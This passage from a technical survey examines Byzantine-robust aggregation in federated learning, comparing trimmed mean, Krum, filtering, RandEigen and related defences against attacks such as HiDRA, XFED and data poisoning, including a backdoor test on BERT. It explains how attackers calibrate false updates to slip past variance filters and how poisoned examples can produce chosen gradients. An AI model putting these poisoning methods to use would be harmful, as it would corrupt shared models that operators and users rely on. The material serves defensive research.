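| 5 | 0.33σ | 0.35σ | Can be unlimited |
| 12 | 0.55σ | 0.59σ | 0.67σ |
| 24 | 0.94σ | 1.04σ | 1.26σ |

Setting f̂ too low is far more dangerous than setting it too high. Suppose a trimmed mean drops 12 values at each end and averages the remaining 27. If 13 workers send the same enormous number, one copy stays in the average and shifts the result by a 27th of its size, so there is no limit to how far they can move the result. Chen, Zhang and Huang recommend setting f̂ as close to f as possible without going below it. They show that Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing stays within 84 times their lower limit. This gives the right order of growth but not a number that an operator can use.

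The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median don't use f̂, so they avoid the risk of setting it too low. But with 51 workers, their κ is about 1 even without attackers, three times that of the trimmed mean with f̂ = 12.

These errors arise mainly when honest updates are lopsided. If 51 honest workers differ only by normally distributed noise, the median typically lies about 0.1σ from their average in each coordinate, well below the worst case. The unbalanced MNIST test by Karimireddy and colleagues, where models trained with the median or Krum never learned the rare digits, is closer to the conditions that produce the worst case.

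### Whether robustness conflicts with learning

A server that must discount unusual workers to be safe may lose the information that made them worth including. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that this conflict affects the two main types of robust aggregation. Rules such as Krum evaluate an update by its distance from a reference point. Other rules, such as the validation defence of Fang and colleagues, evaluate it by how the model performs on test data after including it.

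The argument about distance starts with a participant that can choose a reference point and a threshold that perfectly separate harmful from harmless updates. This participant must already know which updates improve the model. Given unlimited computing time, it could search for such updates and build a good model alone, so it would gain nothing from the others. Any participant that knows less will accept some harmful updates, and an attacker can send one in every round.

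Under rules that use test data, how well a participant judges updates depends on its data. Raynal and Troncoso gave one of ten participants a random tenth of the MNIST training images and had it judge the others' updates. They counted an update as harmful if it failed the same test on the full data set. Although all participants were honest, this one accepted 32 per cent of the harmful updates under one rule and 37 per cent under another. With more images, it judged updates better but had less to learn from the others.

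They also attacked three distance-based rules in training. With a form of clipping in which each user measures distance from its own update, a larger radius sped up both honest users' learning and the attacker's takeover. A radius of 0.5 almost stopped the attack, but accuracy did not improve within 50 epochs even when nobody attacked. When users set the radius from the spread of the updates they received, the attacker could nearly triple the radius by increasing that spread.

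In a diabetes-prediction task with two malicious users among ten, the error rate settled at 32 per cent, the same as the best result in the study that the setup was copied from. But the models had learned to answer "no diabetes" for every patient. Someone who looked only at the error rate would have thought the defence had worked.

The settings of these tests may have caused some of the damage. On MNIST, Multi-Krum averaged about 11 of 20 updates, which corresponds to an f̂ of 8 or 9, although there were only two attackers. Under Chen, Zhang and Huang's limit, this raises the smallest possible κ at least sixfold. In a driving task, Raynal and Troncoso compare an error of 0.25 after 300 epochs with a published error of 0.107 after 3,000, so shorter training may explain part of the gap.

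The theoretical argument has a larger gap. A server can limit the harm without identifying every harmful update, and (f, κ)-robustness requires only that the harm be limited. The argument also considers what a participant can judge from its own knowledge, whereas Krum compares each worker's update with the others, so even a server with no data can make use of an honest majority. An attacker's influence also doesn't necessarily add up without limit, because the honest gradients pull the model back more strongly as it moves away from the minimum of the honest workers' loss.

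Defenders of worst-case guarantees can therefore ask whether workers do better together than alone. Suppose the honest workers' losses are bowls of the same shape, with curvature μ and minima in different places. A worker that trains alone ends at its own minimum, where the honest workers' average loss is, on average across workers, G²/(2μ) above its lowest value. Allouah and colleagues prove that for robust training with full gradients, this excess approaches at most κ·G²/(2μ), so collaboration is better on average whenever κ is below 1, even though the server never identifies an attacker.

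For the trimmed mean with 51 workers, the proven κ stays below 1 for up to five Byzantine workers. With 12 Byzantine workers, it is 3.9, and the proof no longer shows that collaboration is better than training alone. The lower limit on any method's loss is only a ninth of the loss from training alone, so a better rule or proof might still show a benefit.

The objection is still partly right. If all honest workers have the same loss function, G is zero and attackers cannot cause a lasting error in this model, but the workers gain little from one another except speed. As their data become more different, the possible benefit of collaborating and the lasting error attackers can cause both grow in proportion to G².

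An attacker can also do more damage if it can send arbitrary vectors. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that Byzantine workers harm performance on new data more than workers with poisoned data do. A server that could verify the workers' calculations would therefore face a weaker attacker, though that attacker could still plant a backdoor through its data. The comparison with training alone does not cover backdoors, because it is based on the average loss on honest data, which a backdoor may hardly change.

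## Aggregators with dimension-free error bounds and the HiDRA attack

A shift of σ in every parameter looks ordinary in each coordinate and in total length, but it stands out along the diagonal, the direction in which all parameters increase equally. If the model has a million parameters and the honest noise is independent across parameters and equally large in each, an honest update typically lies σ from the average along the diagonal, while the shifted update lies 1,000σ away.

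Strong aggregators search for a direction in which the updates vary too much and limit the variation along it. Let ε be the fraction of workers that are Byzantine, d the number of parameters, and S the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any one direction. If the noise is independent across parameters with the same standard deviation σ in each, then S = σ. The bias of a strong aggregator is at most of the order √ε·S, whereas the bounds for older rules are of the order √(εd)·S. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine and a million parameters, the two bounds are about 0.45S and 447S before constant factors.

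Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, compare the known rules:

| Rule | Order of the bias | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | √(εd)·S | n·d |
| Filtering | √ε·S | ε·n·d³ |
| No-Regret | √ε·S | (n + d³)·d |
| Sum-of-squares | √ε·S | Polynomial, but impractical above ten parameters |
| Tukey median | √ε·S | Exponential in d for the best known methods |

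Statisticians have known since Tukey's 1960 work that an error independent of the dimension d is possible, but the first polynomial-time algorithms to achieve it appeared only about a decade ago.

### How filtering works

Filtering relies on a link between variance and bias. Suppose a share ε of the updates lies at distance D from the honest average, all in the same direction. These updates move the overall average by ε·D and add ε·(1−ε)·D² to the variance in that direction. If the server accepts a variance of at most ξ, then D is at most √(ξ/(ε·(1−ε))), which limits the bias to

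√(ε/(1−ε)) · √ξ

The error bound does not depend on the number of parameters. When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the bound is half of √ξ. The server may also discard some honest updates by mistake, which adds an error of the same order.

The server sets ξ to k·S², where k is usually between √20 (about 4.5) and 9, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the weighted average of the updates, starting with equal weights.
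2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is at most ξ, it outputs the average and stops.
4. Otherwise, it measures each update's squared distance from the average along that direction, τᵢ, and multiplies the update's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ. The furthest update gets weight zero.
5. It rescales the weights to sum to one and returns to the first step.

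In the five-worker example from the first section, where the Byzantine worker sends (9, 8), the largest variance is 15.5, in a direction close to the diagonal. The largest variance of the honest updates alone is 0.72, so with k = √20 the limit ξ is 3.2. Since 15.5 exceeds this limit, the server starts filtering. The Byzantine update loses all its weight, and the honest ones lose between 3 and 13 per cent of theirs. The new average is (1.51, 1.78), close to the honest average of (1.5, 1.75). The largest variance is now below the limit, so the server stops filtering.

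If the Byzantine worker sends (2.5, 1.5) instead, the variance never exceeds the limit and the server outputs the plain average, (1.7, 1.7). The error is 0.21, compared with 1.03 for Krum, which selects the Byzantine update. Filtering can limit the error without identifying every attacker, because an update that passes is only one of many in the average and cannot add too much variance.

No-Regret, the other strong rule that has been practical to test, reduces the weights more gradually and caps the weight of any single update. Both rules need an estimate of S, which normally comes from clean data.

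### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer rule applies this idea to a random sample of coordinates, which keeps the calculation small even for a large model. The server finds the direction of greatest variance within the sample and drops the workers whose updates lie furthest out along it. It may repeat this with other samples, and it then averages the updates from the workers it never dropped.

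The server checks only one direction in each pass and starts every pass with all the workers, which colluding attackers can exploit. Suppose 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine and the server drops 12 in each pass. Three Byzantine workers add a large number to every even-numbered parameter, and three subtract the same number. The other six add half that number to every odd-numbered parameter and otherwise send the honest average.

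The first six Byzantine workers create the greatest variance in almost any sample, and the direction the server finds involves only even-numbered parameters. The server therefore drops these six and some honest workers. The other six Byzantine workers look ordinary along this direction, so they survive every pass and enter the average. The error grows without limit as the numbers grow. Filtering would remove the first group and then find the second group's direction.

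*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* gives the same reason for not counting divide-and-conquer as a strong aggregator: the rule considers only false updates that line up with the direction of greatest variance. The rule did well against the attacks its designers first tried, but the example shows that this does not guarantee a bound on the bias.

### How HiDRA exploits the chunks

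Filtering, as usually implemented, builds a d × d matrix of the covariances between every pair of the model's d parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the direction of greatest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. The time grows with d³, so the same calculation would take about 57 days for a network with 320,000 parameters, and the server may have to repeat it up to 2·ε·n times per round.

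Practical versions avoid this by cutting every update into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters. The server filters each chunk separately and joins the results. Computation time rises quickly with chunk size. In tests reported in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, one training step took about 35 seconds with chunks of 1,000 and 263 seconds with chunks of 5,000.

Choudhary and colleagues' attack, HiDRA, exploits the separate filters. In each chunk, the attacker computes the honest average, moves from that point in the direction opposite to the average vector, and stops just before the variance reaches ξ. All Byzantine workers send the resulting vector. Because the variance stays below ξ, the filter keeps them all at full weight.

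With ε at 0.2 and ξ at √20 times the honest variance, the false vector lies about 4.5 honest standard deviations from the average. It moves the chunk's average by about 0.9 standard deviations, close to the most that any attacker could achieve. Against a filter that treats the whole update as one chunk, HiDRA would do no more damage than this, and would only confirm that the theoretical bound is nearly tight.

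With c chunks, the attacker gets this error c times over. Errors in different chunks are at right angles to one another, so their squares add and the total length grows with √c. Choudhary and colleagues state the total as at least

√(ε·c) · √( ξ / (ε + (1−ε)²) )

Their network for MNIST has about 320,000 parameters, split into 320 chunks. They take 10⁻⁵ as the largest honest variance in any chunk, which gives ξ = √20·10⁻⁵, or 4.47·10⁻⁵. With ε = 0.2, the first factor is √64 = 8 and the second is √(4.47·10⁻⁵/0.84) = 0.0073, so the bias is about 0.058. A single filter with the same ξ would allow a bias of 0.0033, about 18 times smaller.

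The formula slightly overstates what the proof supports, because the proof subtracts the honest variance from ξ. With that correction, the result is 0.051. The bias grows with the number of chunks, which is d/1,000. It therefore still grows like √(εd), as for the trimmed mean, but chunking reduces it by a constant factor.

Choudhary and colleagues measured the bias in the tenth training round and found that it almost exactly matched the value given by the formula. They argue that a separate ξ for each chunk would not remove the problem, because ξ must always exceed the natural variance or the server discards honest updates. But separate values could reduce the damage, because a single ξ set by the noisiest chunk gives the attacker extra room in every quieter one.

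### What the attack did to training

The tests used 100 workers with similar data, 20 of them Byzantine, and chunks of 1,000 parameters. The workers trained small convolutional networks for 100 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for 400 rounds on CIFAR-10, where the network had 1.7 million parameters. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Defence and attacker | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
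|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, attacker sees all updates | 87 | 70 | 62 |
| Filtering, attacker sees only its own workers' updates | 86 | 65 | 26 |
| No-Regret, attacker sees all updates | 87 | 70 | Not run |

HiDRA reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94 to 7 per cent, worse than guessing. In the same setting, the older attacks that the researchers ran to the end, including inner product manipulation, reduced it by less than five percentage points. HiDRA's error points in the same direction as that of inner product manipulation, but HiDRA calculates how large an error the filter will accept.

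HiDRA also works with fewer attackers, but its effect then varies more between datasets. With 5 per cent of the workers Byzantine, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74 points. With 10 per cent, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a little over 20 points. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, most of the loss came as the Byzantine share rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The attacker's knowledge matters most on CIFAR-10, where estimates of the honest average from 20 workers' updates were much less accurate.

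Filtering gave zero weight to every false update from Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean, so the bias was zero. But filtering removed these updates one at a time and searched again for the direction of greatest variance each time. This made training so slow that Choudhary and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds. An attacker who only wants to delay training could therefore send updates that the server is certain to reject.

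HiDRA is easy to recognize because all its vectors are identical, and Choudhary and colleagues say a defence aimed at it could detect this. Their tests refute the claim that chunked filtering keeps its dimension-free bound. They did not test filters that process the whole update, so their results are weaker evidence about those.

### Whether the computation is a real obstacle

Choudhary and colleagues call the computational bottleneck fundamental to strong aggregation. They show by reduction that anyone with a fast strong aggregator could also quickly find the direction of greatest variance, at least for one type of input.

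The input consists of honest vectors with equal noise in all directions and false vectors of about the same length, √d, divided equally between two perpendicular directions. The direction of greatest variance is then approximately the difference between those two directions. The false vectors shift the plain average but barely affect the strong aggregate, so the difference between the average and the aggregate points toward the false vectors. The vectors that extend furthest along this difference are the false ones. Scaling two perpendicular false vectors to length 1 and subtracting one from the other gives the approximate direction of greatest variance. Apart from computing the strong aggregate, this takes time proportional to n·d.

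This proves that strong aggregation is about as hard as finding the direction of greatest variance for such inputs, but not that finding the direction is hard. The main text usually gives the number of steps as d³, but the footnotes say that approximate methods need only about n²·d, which is far less when there are fewer workers (n) than parameters (d).

With few workers, the server can even find the exact direction of greatest variance with this amount of computation. The updates vary only along linear combinations of their deviations from the average, so this direction must be one of those combinations. The server computes the scalar product of every pair of deviations, which gives an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one. The top eigenvector of this smaller matrix contains the weights of the combination.

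For 100 workers and 320,000 parameters, n²·d is 3.2 billion multiplications, about ten million times fewer than d³. Krum does nearly the same work when it computes all pairwise distances. The server can add up the scalar products piece by piece, so it never needs much memory, and it can reuse the table of products each time it changes the weights. The server therefore had no computational need for chunks in the setting where Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA.

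Choudhary and colleagues mention two other fast algorithms, both from 2019, whose running time is nearly proportional to n·d. They set one aside because no existing version of the optimization solver it needs is fast enough for large d. Its running time also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is 15,625 at ε = 0.2. They set the other aside because its analysis assumes that the number of directions the attacker has corrupted is known.

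### How many workers a dimension-free bound needs

With few workers, finding the direction takes little computation, but the guarantee is weaker. The bound is a multiple of S, which grows with d when the server has far fewer updates than parameters.

Independent noise vectors in high dimension are nearly at right angles to one another. Each honest update lies about √d·σ from the average, so in the direction of its own deviation it adds d·σ²/n to the sample variance, even if the other updates add nothing. With 100 workers and 320,000 parameters, this is 3,200σ², although the true variance in every direction is only σ². A server that used σ² as its threshold would therefore discard the honest updates.

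A standard result for equal, independent bell-curve noise puts the largest standard deviation among n updates at about (1 + √(d/n))·σ. Inserting this into Choudhary and colleagues' formula, with ε = 0.2 and ξ at √20 times the largest honest variance, gives the following estimates for 320,000 parameters:

| Workers | Bias, filtering whole updates | Bias, filtering 320 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59σ | 77σ |
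| 10,000 | 6.9σ | 24σ |
| 320,000 | 2.1σ | 19σ |
| Unlimited | 1.0σ | 18σ |

With 100 workers, removing the chunks would reduce the bias by less than a quarter. The chunks become the main problem only with thousands of workers. Both kinds of filtering still beat the trimmed mean, whose error of 0.42σ per parameter adds up to about 238σ. By comparison, a total error of 59σ is only 0.1σ per parameter. Filtering with 100 workers therefore gives useful protection, but its total error is far above the 1σ that "dimension-free" suggests.

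Real noise is less even than this and often concentrates in a limited number of directions. The relevant dimension is then smaller than d, and fewer workers may be enough. We can't work out how many from HiDRA's results, because Choudhary and colleagues report the bias but not how the honest variance is distributed.

Whatever the noise, the deviations of n updates from their average span at most n−1 directions, so their total variance is at most n−1 times the largest variance in one direction. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* replaces the total variance in guarantees of the (f, κ) type with the largest directional variance and notes that this can improve the error by a factor of √d. A gain of √d requires more than d honest workers. With 80 honest workers, the factor is at most √79, or about 8.9, however large the model is.

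The same limit applies when honest workers disagree because their data differ. A strong aggregator's error bound depends on the disagreement in the worst single direction instead of the total across all directions. This helps a great deal if 80 workers disagree equally in 79 directions, but hardly at all if they fall into two groups, such as speakers of two languages, because nearly all the disagreement then lies in one direction.

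### RandEigen, a randomized filter

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) responds directly to HiDRA with a filter called RandEigen, whose running time is nearly proportional to n·d. RandEigen uses no chunks and no preset limit on the variance, so the server doesn't need clean data to estimate S.

The server first multiplies each update by a random matrix, which shortens it to roughly a thousand numbers while nearly preserving the distances between updates. It then finds the direction of greatest variance among the shortened updates by repeated multiplication. The server always removes the update furthest from the average along this direction, and removes each of the others with a probability proportional to its distance from the average. It repeats the search and removal until the largest variance stops changing, then averages the original versions of the remaining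 updates.

For a network with 2¹⁸ parameters (about 262,000), the published settings shorten each update to about 1,250 numbers. With 100 workers, each row in the table of scalar products has only 100 entries, so the exact method should take even less computation than the random projection. The projection saves work only with more than about 1,250 workers.

The tests used 100 workers for the image tasks and 20 for fine-tuning BERT to judge whether film reviews are positive. BERT is a language model with about 2²⁷ parameters. A fifth of the workers were Byzantine. The table shows accuracy under HiDRA.

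| Task | RandEigen | Filtering in chunks | No-Regret in chunks | RandEigen, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 94.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 81.1% |
| BERT, film reviews | 92.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 92.5% |

RandEigen needed about two seconds per training step, compared with 35 to 40 for the chunked rules. It also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack on BERT from 100 to 6.6 per cent, although chunked filtering reduced it almost as much, to 9.1 per cent.

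These results are good evidence that a server can filter whole updates with a reasonable amount of computation, and that doing so stops HiDRA in its published form. That form is tuned to chunks of 1,000 parameters, and its errors in the separate chunks add up to a large error in one direction, which a filter for whole updates can detect. An attacker who knew about RandEigen would instead keep the variance of the whole vector below the honest maximum. The main experiments don't test such an attack, although the paper's threat model allows an attacker who knows everything except the server's random choices. By the estimate above, with 100 workers that attacker could still introduce considerable error without being filtered out.

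RandEigen's theorem does not apply to the main tests, because it assumes that fewer than one worker in twelve is Byzantine and those tests have one in five. One of RandEigen's safeguards also has no effect at that share (ε = 0.2), because the server is supposed to stop once fewer than (1−5ε)·n updates remain, and that threshold is then zero.

Even where the theorem applies, its constant is large. The expected bias is at most

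√20 · (2/ε + 2) · S

The bound is 116S with one worker in twelve Byzantine, 188S with one in twenty and 903S with one in a hundred. Having fewer attackers cannot make the real danger greater, so this increase must come from the proof. For the MNIST network, √d is 512, so with 1 per cent Byzantine workers the dimension-free bound is larger than √d·S. RandEigen is near-optimal, as the paper claims, in the sense that its bias does not grow with d for a fixed ε.

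The designers also acknowledge that bounding the bias in each step does not rule out attacks whose small errors add up over many steps.

### Using past rounds or clean data

If one round supplies too few updates to show which directions are normal, a server can also use the history of training, as *SpectralKrum* does. The server keeps its last 50 aggregates, finds up to 50 directions in which they vary most, and runs Krum on the new updates' components in those directions. It then rejects any selected update whose component outside those directions is too large. This method has no proven dimension-free error bound, and an attacker can aim its error along the permitted directions.

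SpectralKrum was less accurate than three other aggregators in tests that trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten workers per round, two of them Byzantine, and very unequal data. Averaged over all rounds and seven settings, one of them without an attack, its accuracy was 46.4 per cent, compared with 53.1 for the geometric median, 52.4 for the trimmed mean and 50.9 for a variant of divide-and-conquer.

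SpectralKrum's main success was against an attack that imitates the directions of past training. It reached 49.7 per cent, compared with 39.6 for the geometric median, but Multi-Krum reached 51.0 in less than a hundredth of the computing time. Without any attack, SpectralKrum was 13 points behind the geometric median, apparently because restricting updates to familiar directions discards useful information when workers' data differ.

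A small set of trustworthy examples helps more. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues assume that the server holds such a set and that the attacker does not know it. The server filters the workers' updates until fewer than p directions have variance above a limit. It then uses the gradient from its clean examples in the p directions with the most remaining variance, where attackers could still hide an error, and the average of the workers' updates in all other directions.

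This combination can work even if most workers are Byzantine, which is impossible for any rule that uses only the updates. It also needs far fewer clean examples than training on them alone. Let σ be the noise in one example's gradient along one direction, and suppose the server has 1,000 clean examples for a model with 320,000 parameters. Their average gradient has an error of about 18σ. If 80 per cent of the workers are honest, p can be 11, and the bound on the clean data's contribution to the error falls to 0.18σ.

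The workers' contribution brings the number of parameters back. For Byzantine workers chosen at random, the limit on the variance must exceed

32 · (σ²/b) · ( 1 + 2d/((1−ε)·n) )

where b is the number of examples per worker. The last factor is close to 1 only if n is much larger than d. Liu and colleagues say openly that their dimension-free rate needs the number of workers to grow in proportion to d. For the factor to fall to 2 in this example, the server would need 800,000 workers.

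With 100 workers, the factor is about 8,000. If each worker holds 600 examples, the bound on the error from the workers' directions is 63σ. Training on the 1,000 clean examples alone, without the workers, gives a better guarantee. The constants in the bound are probably far from tight, so the method may do much better in practice than its bound.

The clean examples must also come from the same distribution as the workers' data. A company could perhaps collect such examples of road signs, but collecting private messages from phones would be much harder.

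## Evidence from realistic deployment conditions

Most of the attack experiments so far gave the attacker control of 5 to 50 per cent of at most 100 workers, and every worker took part in every round. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such conditions make untargeted attacks look far more dangerous than they would be in a production system. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard learns to predict words from data on users' phones. According to the paper, deployed federated applications at the time used only plain averaging as their aggregation rule.

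### The cost of controlling workers

Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its workers would be about 250 million phones. To send false updates, an attacker has to break into each phone's operating system or buy phones, at about $25 each, and modify them. The attacker must also hide from anti-malware services and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues think anyone with that much access would sooner steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach at least 10% of phones, but would probably control the server as well, which the usual threat model rules out.

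| Setting | Earlier studies of untargeted attacks | Practical range according to Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in total | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organizations |
| Workers per round | All | A small fraction of devices, or all organizations |
| Byzantine share, false updates | 20 to 50% | At most 0.01% |
| Byzantine share, poisoned data only | – | At most 0.1% |

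Some researchers consider two kinds of attacker realistic. The first breaks into devices, sees the current model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and adapts its false updates to it. The second never sees the model and can only corrupt the data on its devices once, before training begins.

Expressing these limits as percentages is questionable because the attacker pays per device. The limits are plausible for Gboard but much less so for a small system. At $25 per phone, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, but a fifth of a system with 10,000 phones costs only $50,000. The practical range also starts at 1,000 devices, where 0.01 per cent is a tenth of one device.

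The limits also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, but some recent attacks rely on them. In the motivating test for *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), the attacker adds one fake worker for every five genuine ones, so it controls a sixth of all workers without breaking into any phone. *XFED* points out that fake workers still have to get past any checks on who is taking part.

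### Damage at very low fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 workers for FEMNIST, 5,000 for Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes) and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The server selected 50 workers per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two. To produce false updates, the attackers trained the model to increase its error on their own data, then scaled the resulting update to suit the server's aggregation rule. The table gives accuracy with plain averaging, as reported in the paper's introduction.

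| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of workers | False updates, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the loss of accuracy on FEMNIST. The introduction reports 10 percentage points for false updates and 2 for poisoned data, but a later section reports about 2 and 5. The difference matters because the researchers argue that a drop from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would be significant for a commercial service.

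They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in production, because most rounds include no Byzantine worker. But they measure the best accuracy the model reaches in any round. Their attacker multiplies its update by an enormous constant against plain averaging, and they note that selecting a single Byzantine worker then prevents any further learning. If 0.01 per cent of all workers are Byzantine and each round selects 50, the probability of selecting at least one is about 0.5 per cent per round and 92 per cent over the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test. In most runs, the reported accuracy therefore probably comes from before the first Byzantine worker was selected, and the final model may be useless.

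Larger rounds make this worse. Production systems may select up to 5,000 workers per round, which raises the probability of a hit in each round to 39 per cent. An operator could return to an earlier model after each hit, but that requires checking the result, which plain averaging does not do.

The evidence for simple defences is better. Norm-bounding scales any update longer than a limit τ down to length τ and then averages the updates, like centered clipping with its reference point fixed at zero. At the practical fractions, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point under norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In most settings this also held when 1 per cent of the workers were Byzantine. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent Byzantine workers to see whether small errors would build up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding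 lost less than five points.

These results fit the theory. An (f, κ)-robust rule may have to allow an error of 0.58σ per coordinate if a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, compared with 0.10σ at 1 per cent and 0.01σ at 0.01 per cent. But sampling workers each round makes f harder to choose. With 1 per cent Byzantine workers and 50 workers per round, there is an average of one attacker every two rounds, but about seven rounds in 500 contain three or more. In those rounds, a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end would let an enormous value through. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe guarantees for randomly sampled workers as an open problem.

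Their conclusions do not extend to backdoors, because they studied only untargeted attacks. They cite earlier work in which simple label flipping planted a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Coordinating thousands of phones usually requires a command server, which investigators can find and shut down. *XFED* removes this requirement. Each Byzantine worker uses only its own data and the global models it has received. It trains honestly to get a local model φ, then sends

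φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖

The attacker chooses μ based on how the global model has changed from round to round. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds barely affect. The length of the resulting vector is μ. The attacker assumes that successive global models differ by roughly as much as honest local models do, so an error of this size should not look unusual.

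The paper defines φ as the whole local model, so the attack shrinks all parameters by the same factor. Every worker starts the round from the same global model, which the server sends out, so the attackers' errors point in nearly the same direction without the attackers exchanging any messages.

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits. FLTrust is a defence that scores each update by comparing it with a gradient the server computes from a small clean data set, here 100 examples.

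| Rule | CIFAR-10, 50 workers | EMNIST, 50,000 workers | Purchase, 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77 | 61 | 71 |
| Median | 26 | 14 | 45 |
| Trimmed mean | 51 | 21 | 61 |
| Multi-Krum | 22 | 16 | 40 |
| FLTrust | 9 | 2 | 3 |

In the EMNIST test, the server selected only 500 workers per round. Sampling from a large population evidently offers little protection when the Byzantine share stays at a fifth. On Purchase, the loss under Multi-Krum was larger with 10,000 workers (40 points) than with 100 (17 points).

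*XFED* explicitly rejects the claim that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. The criticism is reasonable, but the paper's experiments do not test it at the fractions of compromised devices in dispute. A fifth of 50,000 workers is 10,000 compromised devices, and the paper's sweep on MNIST goes down only to 1 per cent, a hundred times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for false updates. In that sweep, 5 per cent was enough to defeat five newer defences that cluster, filter or reweight updates. The study does show that an attacker with many devices does not need them to communicate with each other, which removes one of the obstacles in the sceptical argument.

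The paper illustrates the threat with malware that detects federated training on a phone and changes the updates before the phone sends them. Real malware such as Triada has taken over Android phones, so taking over the phone is possible. The rest of the scenario is hypothetical, and the attacks in both studies took place in simulations.

### Poisoned data as a substitute for false gradients

An attacker who can only change the data on a device needs much less access than one who rewrites its updates. In some models this makes no difference. Linear regression predicts θ·x from the features x, and with squared error (halved, for convenience) the gradient for one example with label y is

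(θ·x − y) · x

To make an honest worker send any chosen vector v, the attacker gives it the single example x = v with label y = θ·v − 1. The prediction error is then 1, so the gradient is v. For θ = (2, 1) and v = (−3, 5), the label is −2.

The attacker doesn't need to know θ if it can use extreme labels. With x = v/M and y = −M for a large number M, the gradient is v·(1 + θ·v/M²), which is close to v for any moderate θ. For M = 100, the example above gives (−2.9997, 4.9995). But an attacker who prepares its data in advance cannot react to the honest updates the way the small-shift attack does.

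The equivalence depends on features and labels being able to take any value, and on the worker using only the poisoned example. Honest examples in the batch dilute its effect, although the attacker can compensate with a larger v unless the software rejects implausible labels.

Classification restricts the attacker more. In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the scalar product of the gradient with θ never falls below about −0.28, whatever data the attacker chooses. Poisoned data can therefore pull the parameters toward zero arbitrarily fast but can push them outward only slowly.

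Neural networks usually have far more parameters than inputs. Fifty CIFAR-10 images contain 153,600 numbers, too few to produce every possible gradient of a network with 1.7 million parameters. In a simpler example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, the derivative of max(x, y) with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no input can produce another value, but an attacker who controls the update can submit any value.

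These limits don't prove that poisoned data is harmless, because an attacker needs to produce only one harmful gradient, not every gradient. Experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues are more reassuring. They flipped labels and varied the amount of poisoned data, since more of it produces longer updates. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 1 per cent of workers Byzantine, even a thousand times the average worker's data had a negligible effect under every aggregation rule tested, including plain averaging. They recommend capping the amount of data each device may use, which requires much less computation than a robust aggregation rule.

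### Hiding individual updates from the server

Besides adding privacy noise, an operator can protect users' data with secure aggregation, which reveals to the server only the sum of all updates. For every parameter, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one worker adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose phones A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 4. A and B share the number 50, A and C share −20, and B and C share 7. In each pair, the first phone adds the shared number to its value and the second subtracts it. A sends 2 + 50 − 20 = 32, B sends 3 − 50 + 7 = −40, and C sends 4 + 20 − 7 = 17. The total is 9, so the server gets the correct average of 3 without learning any of the three values. In practice, the numbers are integers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value reveals nothing. The protocol also needs a way to remove the masks of phones that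 drop out.

The median of the masked values would be 17, which is meaningless. Krum also fails, because distances between masked vectors are unrelated to distances between the real ones. Secure aggregation therefore means returning to the plain average, which a single enormous value can corrupt.

The workers and the server could compute a robust rule under encryption. With 5,000 workers, Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of vectors, which takes more than 10¹³ multiplications for a model with a million parameters, even without encryption. Norm-bounding is much better suited to this because it checks each update separately. Each worker can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that its update's norm is within the bound and reveals nothing else about the update. Centered clipping can work the same way, since every worker can know the reference point used for clipping.

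Another option is bucketing, with secure aggregation inside each group, so that the server sees only the group averages. With random groups of ten, the share of groups that contain an attacker depends heavily on the Byzantine fraction:

| Byzantine workers | Groups of ten with at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 89% |

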